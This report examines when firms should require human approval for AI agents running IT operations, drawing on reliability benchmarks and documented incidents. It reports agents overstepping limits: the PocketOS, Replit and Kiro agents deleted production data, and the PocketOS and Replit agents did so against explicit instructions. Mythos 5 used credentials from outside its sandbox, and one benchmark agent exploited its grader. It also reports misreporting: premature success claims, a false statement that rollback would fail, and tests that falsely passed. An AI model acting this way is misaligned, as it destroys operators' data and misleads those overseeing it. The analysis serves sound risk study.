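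The main weakness of the limits view is that someone has to write the limits and keep them secure. As Kephart and Chess foresaw, an attacker who changes a self-managing system's policies can do far more damage than one who takes over a single machine. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a study of agents in the pipelines that test and release software, found that current systems stay safe by letting agents work on what passes through the pipeline but not on its controls. It predicts growing pressure on this boundary. In CNCF's own forecast, agents would cross it by turning legal and security requirements into limits and putting those limits into effect. If nobody reviews that step, people will no longer be setting the rules or approving the actions.

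### When approval pays

All three views involve a judgement about whether approval prevents more harm than it costs. A simple rule makes that judgement explicit. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a proposed action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *r* is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer stops.
- *c* is the cost of the review itself.
- *D* is the cost of the delay while the action waits.

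Without approval, the expected loss from each proposal is *p* × *L*. With approval, a share of the harmful proposals, 1 − *r*, still gets through, and the firm also pays for the review and the delay. The expected cost is then (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* + *c* + *D*. Approval is the cheaper choice when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *D*.

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of having a reviewer. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more general test, which compares how often people and machines miss failures or raise false alarms, and what each error costs. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra use similar economic reasoning to decide where AI agents should need approval.

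The four cases below use invented figures. Each review costs $20 of an engineer's time and each delay costs $500, so *c* + *D* is $520.

| Proposed action | *r* | *p* | *L* | Loss prevented, *r* × *p* × *L* | Expected cost without approval | Expected cost with approval | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 0.5 | 1% | $500 | $2.50 | $5 | $522.50 | Delegate |
| Delete a database | 0.5 | 0.1% | $20 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,520 | Require approval |
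| Delete a database, with an inattentive reviewer | 0.02 | 0.1% | $20 million | $400 | $20,000 | $20,120 | Block it or make it reversible |
| Delete a database that has tested backups | 0.5 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $25 | $50 | $545 | Delegate |

For the restart, approval costs about 200 times as much as it saves. That would change if a bad restart could cause a major outage. With the same *r* and *p*, approval saves more than it costs once *L* exceeds $104,000, which is well within the range of losses in Uptime Institute's survey.

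The first deletion shows why the approval view is attractive. The reviewer misses half of the harmful proposals, but the stakes are so high that catching only one in 38 would cover the cost of review.

If an inattentive reviewer catches only one in 50 mistakes, requiring approval costs more than it saves. But letting the agent delete databases without approval would still carry an expected loss of $20,000 per proposal. The rule only compares approval with no approval, and here both are bad, so the firm should block the action or make it reversible.

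Tested backups reduce the expected cost to $50 without any approval, compared with $10,520 with a careful reviewer and no backups. The firm should buy backups first unless they cost more than about $10,470 per proposed deletion. This is the strongest argument for the limits view, though it depends on the backups working when someone needs them.

Some of these results depend on the cost of delay. A restart during an outage is urgent, but most deletions can wait until the next morning at no cost. If *D* is zero, the cost of approval falls to $20. Even the inattentive reviewer is then worth having, although the expected loss of $19,600 per proposal is still far too high. Requiring approval would also save a net $5 for the database with backups. A firm that applies the same approval policy to urgent and non-urgent actions will therefore get many of them wrong.

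### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on *p*, which firms usually don't know for rare mistakes. A firm would need to see about 3,000 deletions without a harmful one to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. If the true figure were 0.001%, a careful reviewer would prevent only $100 of loss per deletion, and the rule would favour delegation. Hidden instructions from an attacker can also raise *p* at any time, so a good record doesn't guarantee future safety.

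Approval records don't show whether it is safe to delegate a task to AI, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and Microsoft both suggest using them to decide what to delegate. A record with no rejections could mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers rarely catch them, and delegation is safe only in the first case.

The value of *r* also depends on how many requests a reviewer gets. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links frequent, uninformative prompts to users who allow everything, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is rational when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. Requiring approval for restarts could therefore cost more than $520 each time if it teaches an engineer to approve requests without reading them, including the request to delete the database.

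The rule also does not account for failures that affect many systems at once. Suppose an agent manages 1,000 databases, each worth $20 million, and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deleting any one of them. If its mistakes are independent, the firm would lose one database on average. If a single error would lead the agent to delete all of them, there is a 0.1% chance of losing $20 billion. The average loss is $20 million either way, but a firm that could survive losing one database might not survive losing them all.

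Reviewers also reject some sound actions. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound restarts, and each rejection prolongs an outage and costs $5,000, this adds about $100 to the average cost of a review. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* counts these false alarms as well as misses. This makes it a fairer test than the simple rule, but it requires additional figures that few firms have.

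Finally, the law or a contract may require a person to make certain decisions, whatever the calculation shows.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions, four about the quantities in the rule and one about who pays.

1. How low is *p*? People who expect agents to take over routine work need harmful proposals to be rare in production, including on faults that the agents have never met before.
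2. How high is *r*? Approval protects a firm only if reviewers can recognise a harmful proposal and still take the trouble to look for one after hundreds of good ones.
3. How large is *D*? If an attacker or an overload spreads within minutes, waiting for a person may cost more than the mistake that the person would prevent.
4. How far can software reduce *L*? The limits view depends on enforced rules, staged releases and rollback turning an expensive mistake into a cheap one, and on these protections holding when an agent fails in a way that nobody planned for.
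5. Who bears *L*? A firm will delegate more readily if its vendor, insurer or customers would pay for the damage, and less readily if its own managers must answer for an action that none of them approved.

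## How reliably AI agents diagnose and repair failures in tests

Whether a firm can safely let an agent act alone depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong (*p* in the approval rule). Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. In recent benchmarks, the strongest models usually named the failing component, but the best agent repaired just under two-thirds of failures.

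### How a test works

In some benchmarks, the agent receives recorded logs and measurements from a past failure and has to name the cause, but it can't change anything. In a live test, researchers deliberately introduce a problem, called an injected fault, into a working application and let the agent try to repair it.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 live tests on three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat program modelled on Slack. Simulated users keep sending requests during each test. In some tests, the researchers set the limit on database connections too low, so requests fail as traffic grows. The agent can read logs and measurements and make certain changes, which vary by test. It has an hour, and a filter on its internet access stops it from looking up the applications' source code.

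When the agent says it has finished, software measures speed and errors for three minutes while the traffic continues. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and damaged no protected data. The agent must pass every check.

Other benchmarks are easier to pass. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and the original ITBench counts it as successful if the alert clears. Restarting the payment service from the earlier example would probably pass both tests, even though the cache would still be faulty.

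### Naming the cause

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the records of 335 real failures, and the best model of the time solved 11.34% of them. That figure is now out of date. In October 2026, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues) tested newer models on 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the right component as the most likely cause in 74 to 87% of cases, depending on the model and its tools. Random guessing would have been right in 5.5%.

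In one of those cases, customers saw errors on a shop's web page. The shopping cart's log contained 609 messages about connections refused by the inventory service, up from 43 before the failure, and the model correctly identified that service as the cause. Some older agents follow a fixed procedure and miss this evidence if the procedure has no step for reading logs. Bi and colleagues found that models did better when they chose what to examine themselves.

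An agent can name the right service without understanding the failure. OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 cases published in June 2026, also checks the steps by which a fault spread. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, but gave a verified causal path in only 61.5% and the complete set of causes in 20.7%. If every verified path came with the right service, about a fifth of the correct names had no verified explanation. Bi and colleagues have since run GPT-6 Astra on 12 of the 500 cases, but they scored only the component it named.

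Coding agents have a similar problem. According to *DataTrace* (2026), between 0.5% and 23.2% of their successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a correct result through a chaotic or unverified process. A diagnosis that is right by luck may not bother an engineer who reads it, but an agent that acts on it might fix one cause and leave the others.

Models did much worse on ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 on-call tasks, including 195 controls in which nothing is wrong. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, a summary of the July 2026 results, reports that the best model identified the cause only 25% of the time and that models invented an implausible cause in up to 40% of cases. Fu and colleagues attribute the 40% figure to the weakest model. Traversal helped create the benchmark and sells AI for this work, so it may benefit if general-purpose models look unready.

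Much of the gap between 25% and 87% probably comes from the choice of cases. ORCA-bench includes failures with several simultaneous causes and varies how precisely the problem is described to the agent. Bi and colleagues left out such failures and told the agent when the problem began. On-call engineers may face either kind of case.

ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that uses recorded data, penalises both missed causes and false ones. An agent that misses any cause scores zero for that attempt, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). If it finds them all, its score is the share of the causes it named that were correct, so naming one true cause and one component that wasn't at fault earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark launched in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%. The newer GPT-6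 Astra had also been tested but wasn't in the top three.

The newest AIOpsLab results are from March 2026. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system solved 66.3% of 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the previous best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3% of a 63-task subset, counting one attempt at each. No AIOpsLab results appear to have been published for stronger models.

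Scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in five about 67% of the time. In production, the failed attempts might do damage before one succeeds.

### From a correct diagnosis to a safe repair

To repair a failure, an agent has to choose an action, apply it to the right component, avoid breaking anything else and check that the service has recovered. It can fail at any of these steps even if its diagnosis is correct. For example, it may correctly find that a service can't look up network addresses, then restart that service, which doesn't fix the lookup.

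Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between diagnosis and repair in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 faults injected into a demonstration shop application. The best language-model methods identified the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when the methods in the study identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, they chose an invalid repair 39.5 to 62.0% of the time. For one method that used the Qwen model, 146 of the 302 chosen repairs were both judged valid and successful on the live system.

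Fu and colleagues tested stronger models in *Incident-Arena*, making 3,000 attempts with ten combinations of model and tools. GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting did best, passing 64.3% of attempts. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may do better.

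The table shows how the 1,948 failed attempts went wrong. The counts overlap because one attempt can fail in several ways.

| What went wrong | Failed attempts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The fault or its damage remained | 809 | Duplicate records were still in the database |
| The repair didn't last | 782 | The new setting disappeared after a restart |
| The agent declared success too early | 756 | A backlog of requests was still clearing |
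| The agent made a change the task didn't permit | 448 | It changed an unrelated part of the system |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | It ran out of time |

Agents often found the right action but still failed the test. They typically took their first correct step within about three minutes, and in 55% of attempts they carried out every action in the model solution. Only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of the failures occurred because the service hadn't recovered when the agent stopped or didn't stay healthy afterwards. Nearly all of the other failures were due to a failed safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 38 attempts, the agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it past the safe maximum.

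Agents were also poor at noticing incomplete repairs. On tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the solution in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those finished, but only 15 passed. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

An engineer has no reason to reject an agent's correct first action, but the agent may cause damage with a change it makes ten minutes later. A firm that relies on approval gates would need to review each later change and check the result.

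Many failed attempts leave the service as broken as before, which wastes time but does no new damage. The 448 attempts with forbidden changes are closer to what *p* measures, and they make up about 15% of the total. A firm could block some of those changes with tighter permissions, but a permitted change can also do harm.

Agents are making fewer harmful mistakes in office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that GPT-4 did accidental harm in 26% of tasks in 2024, for instance by sending an email to the wrong person, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.9% in June 2026. A few of the remaining mistakes were irreversible. The 1.9% rate is still 19 times the rate in the earlier database example, although sending email and deleting databases are very different tasks.

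*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on network and IT operations more broadly. Like the audit of 22 systems, it found much stronger evidence for diagnosis than for making changes.

### Why injected faults may be easier than real ones

Researchers who inject a fault know what they broke and when, so they can score an agent's answer. But Zhao and colleagues point out that real failures may develop gradually, overlap, follow from a company policy or begin at an outside supplier. An agent may also learn to recognise the kinds of faults that researchers often inject.

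Selecting clean cases can make a test easier still. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348. They most often rejected a case because the system was already misbehaving before the fault, or because the records contained no sign of the fault. Excluding such cases is reasonable for a fair comparison, but on-call engineers still have to handle them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) concludes that overly simple benchmarks may have led researchers to overestimate how well diagnosis methods work.

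Some newer tests are more realistic. *SREGym* (2026) has 90 live problems with background noise and failures that occur together or sustain themselves, like the retry overload described earlier. Agents' results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so a firm whose incidents are mostly of one kind could see results far from the average.

An agent may also pass a test without repairing the failure. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own commands on the grading machine. Fu and colleagues then had other agents look for loopholes before finalising the tasks.

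Tests can also make agents look worse than they would be at work. Fu and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the model kept refusing because the task resembled hacking, and their one-hour limit especially disadvantaged the two GPT-6 models. A company's own agent might have more time, the right permissions and notes from past incidents. Benchmark scores are therefore a rough guide to performance in production and could be too high or too low.

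### Getting it right every time

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would then complete about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰), and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete about 98%. Attempts in *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps. At 99% per step, an agent would complete only about half of tasks that long.

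This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 20-step task would rise from 82% to about 90%. But one mistake can also lead to others, because an agent that settles early on the wrong explanation for a failure may choose every later step to fit it.

A firm also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Most of the errors involved understanding images, which matter less in operations than logs do. The exam is therefore evidence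 that models are inconsistent, but weaker evidence of how inconsistent an operations agent would be.

The gap can be much larger when agents carry out whole tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, GPT-5.4 completed 91.12% of tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 30.62% on every try. It failed at least once on more than two-thirds of the tasks, but a company that stopped testing each task after the first success might conclude that the agent could do nearly all of them and leave customers to discover the failures.

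Newer models complete more tasks consistently, but the share they complete at least once is growing faster. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75.2% of general tasks on all three tries, up from 70.8% for Opus 4.6, and 91.3% at least once, up from 80.8%. A successful demonstration may therefore be a worse guide than before to how reliably a new model will perform.

### How much evidence a rare disaster needs

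Some mistakes are too rare to appear in a benchmark and too expensive to ignore. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of causing a disaster each time it does a certain job. The probability that it gets through *n* independent runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible after *n* clean runs, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The earlier figure of 3,000 deletions came from this formula. The last column below assumes a firm's agent does the job ten times a day.

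| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% (exact formula) | Half a day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |

The first row is a real case from *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, in which six models tried to repair five injected faults and three of the models fixed all five. A model that fails almost half the time could still get a perfect score on so few tasks. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

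Cost might not be the main obstacle to 300,000 runs. GPT-6 Astra's attempts in *Incident-Arena* averaged $3.28 each in model fees, so 300,000 would cost just under $1 million, plus the machines. A large company could pay that to protect a $20 million database.

The assumptions behind the bound would be much harder to meet. The runs have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running the 20 *Incident-Arena* tasks 15,000 times each would mostly show how the agent handles those 20 tasks. The test also has to detect every disaster, including a deleted backup that nobody misses for six months. Even then, the bound wouldn't cover attacks such as the hidden instructions described earlier.

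Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing alone can't confirm that software meets targets such as one failure in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. They also calculated that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for a year without failure has only about an even chance of running another year without failure.

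Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular workaround, running several separately written programs and assuming they wouldn't all fail together. Separate programs can fail on the same inputs, and proving that they rarely do would take just as much testing. Their argument also applies to using one AI model to check another. A second model may well catch mistakes, but a firm can't multiply the two models' error rates to claim a very low combined rate.

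Few companies need the reliability of an airliner, and restarting a server doesn't require it. A few hundred runs may be enough to measure how often an agent makes common, minor mistakes. Firms need the most runs for rare and irreversible actions, which are also the actions they have the fewest runs for.

### When the model or the system changes

Clean runs are evidence about the agent that produced them, so if the vendor replaces the model, a firm that wants the 3/*n* bound has to start counting again. The old runs are still somewhat useful because a new version often resembles its predecessor, but that resemblance can't support a claim as precise as 1 in 100,000.

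Behaviour can change a great deal from one version to the next. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A firm using the Mythos 5 results would therefore have overestimated the rate for Mythos 5.2 about twelvefold. Mythos 5.2 also produced statements that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

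An update can also help with one task and hurt with another. GPT-6 Astra repaired 59% of failures in *Incident-Arena*, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower than Sol on ITBench-AA, which tests only diagnosis. A firm that upgraded because of the repair results might get worse diagnoses.

An agent's record can also become outdated when the company changes its own systems. The agent may have a good record of restarting the payment service, but if engineers then move the service to a different database, the same restart could interrupt a long-running write. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating a representative set of past failures after each update to the model, its tools or its instructions. After an important change, they would restrict the agent to observing until it passes again.

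### The comparison with human operators

An obvious objection is that no company requires a human administrator to delete 3,000 databases correctly before granting access, and people would probably fail a standard of 1 in 100,000. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test on live databases in which trained human administrators failed to safely repair 6.6% of difficult problems.

To be worth using, an agent has to do at least as well as the engineers it would replace, with the same backups and other protections, but it doesn't have to be perfect. DBA-Bench gives no evidence that agents meet this standard, because the best automated system it tested safely repaired only 17.9% of failures. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap with engineers since July.

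Even if agents and engineers made errors at the same rate, the risks would differ. Copies of an agent may all make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of 1,000 databases, while engineers make different ones. An engineer also works slowly enough that a colleague may notice a bad change before it reaches every server. And managers can watch an engineer for years before giving them the most dangerous work, whereas vendors now replace models every few months.

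For frequent actions such as restarts, a firm can find out whether the agent fails more often than its engineers by assigning incidents to them at random, a controlled comparison that would earn an E4 grade. It would need roughly 2,300 incidents in each group to reliably tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, which is feasible for a large company. There will never be enough cases to do this for deleting a production database. Companies don't have statistical proof that their engineers are safe at this either, which is why many keep backups and have a second person check.

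## When AI agents damaged live systems

Since July 2025, AI agents have deleted production databases and other live systems at several companies. In the best-documented cases, the agent had permission to do much more than its task required, and nobody had to approve the deletion. Most public accounts come from the companies involved or from unnamed employees, and they often differ on whether the AI, its user or a supplier was to blame.

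### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Nobody has said publicly what the engineers wanted Kiro to change, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable its choice was.

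AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. A change like this normally needs a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it. According to Amazon, Kiro also requests authorisation before every action by default. The company hasn't said whether an engineer had switched those requests off or had approved the deletion.

The damage was limited to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It hasn't explained how engineers restored the service or why this took 13 hours. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production and gave staff more training.

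Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool, or with none. It called AI's involvement a "coincidence" in comments that appear in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The outage required both overly broad permissions and a bad choice to delete the environment. Amazon is right that the role was too broad, and an engineer with that role could have deleted the same environment by hand. According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to delete it, and Amazon doesn't deny this in its statement. Amazon has a reason to blame the permissions rather than Kiro, because it sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it weekly. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and hard to check.

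Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early 2026. During the longest, customers couldn't check out or see their account details or prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents both the press reports and Amazon's denial.

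The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that line was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported on a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. He wrote that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

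Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also blames its own systems, which let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance, but it hasn't said what the engineer was trying to do, how much damage the incident caused or how the team repaired it.

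Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. This could be true even if Treadwell's note is genuine, because extra checks on every change to a critical system would apply to all engineers, not just those who use AI. The removed line is harder to interpret, since somebody may have cut it for being either wrong or embarrassing. The public evidence therefore supports AI involvement in one incident but doesn't establish whether AI was involved in the others.

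Even in Amazon's version, the person between the AI and the live system followed the AI's bad advice. The tool only needed to give advice, which is L1 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, to contribute to the damage. Withholding write access from an agent limits what it can do directly, but engineers can still follow its mistaken advice.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

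PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion, which took nine seconds, required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

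The agent ran a destructive command even though its written instructions prohibited this unless the user asked for it. Railway had a stronger safeguard, a 48-hour delay during which customers could undo a deletion, but it applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. The agent sent its command through the company's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately and nobody had to confirm them. PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared along with the database because, according to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume.

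The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

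Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, though he admits that the design steered them towards the broadest kind. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes limits on where an ordinary token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's storage.

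The agent's reason for the deletion is also in some doubt. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This statement is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, much weaker than the command and the token's permissions, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. Much of the coverage, including TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, treated the statement as a confession.

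PocketOS was also lucky to get its data back. Eleven days before its database disappeared, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A later customer wiped the data inside a database without deleting the volume and asked for the same rescue PocketOS had received. Railway replied in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that these were "two very different scenarios". If the agent had emptied PocketOS's database and left the volume in place, the data might have been much harder to recover.

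### Replit, a course website and a Swedish television series

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent still had access to the production database and deleted the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

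Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. A clean-up of duplicates then destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev restored it with help from AWS support. He doesn't put all the blame on the agent, because letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

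It is less certain that an agent caused the loss of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent onto a server and that the agent had deleted the finished episodes. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) also includes a response from Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, who said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". Her statement doesn't rule out that a person used AI in some way. There is no public account of what the agent was doing on the server or what it had permission to do.

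Lindqvist said that Mastiff's backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Several organisations have tried to list the incidents beyond these well-known ones. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, count 188 incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and online discussions, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand.

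Halamish and Tokarev did this work for Cyera, a data security company that gains customers if firms worry about AI agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of Cyera's product for controlling such agents.

The count has problems. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, with no explanation of the difference. Some cases have little to do with corporate infrastructure, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a user's complaint that an agent had wiped much of a Windows computer's main drive. Three incidents listed as separate each involved a $47,000 bill, so the same story may appear more than once.

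Lists like this can also preserve early mistakes. Halamish and Tokarev describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although they wrote a month after Railway recovered the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, also records "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database's entry mentions the recovery.

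Still, the collection shows what kinds of damage occur. In the largest group, 65 incidents, an agent deleted something, such as a database, files or cloud resources. Another 23 involved damage that wasn't immediately visible, including invented records and tests that falsely appeared to pass. Companies may never notice such failures, or may keep quiet about them, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that many cases go unreported.

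### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

To estimate how often agents make harmful mistakes (*p* in the approval rule), a firm needs the number of failures and the number of attempts. Incident lists contain only some of the failures. If agents made 65 bad deletions in the period Cyera studied, the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 if they carried out 65,000 deletions in total, and 1 in a million if they carried out 65 million. If only one bad deletion in ten became public, both estimates would be ten times too low.

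The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If incidents grew tenfold while agents did twenty times as much work, the failure rate would have halved. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories, which would increase the count even if incidents were no more frequent.

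Data on ordinary outages also shows this problem. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor". Uptime Institute, where they work, collected 111 public reports of outages in 2022 and 122 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of data centre operators in its surveys who said they had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 60% to 50%. The public reports alone would have suggested a slight increase in outages.

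A company with good logs can track its agents' errors better than any public list can, because it can count every action the agents took and every one that engineers had to undo.

### Failures with no AI agent

People also cause outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that human error contributed to nine out of ten outages, though they don't count it as a primary cause. For the previous year, ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* gives Uptime's estimate that people played a direct or indirect role in 66 to 80% of serious incidents.

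These figures don't show that agents would do better. People design, maintain and operate nearly all of these systems, so they would contribute to most outages even if they rarely made mistakes. The definition would also cover most of the AI cases. For example, somebody at PocketOS stored a powerful token in a file, and somebody at Amazon gave an engineer too broad a role.

The leading cause of outages related to human error is failure to follow established procedures, according to Uptime Institute (2026). Automating a procedure with a fixed script prevents steps from being skipped through fatigue. But the AI agents at Replit and PocketOS acted against explicit written instructions, so a firm can't assume that replacing people with agents would remove this kind of error.

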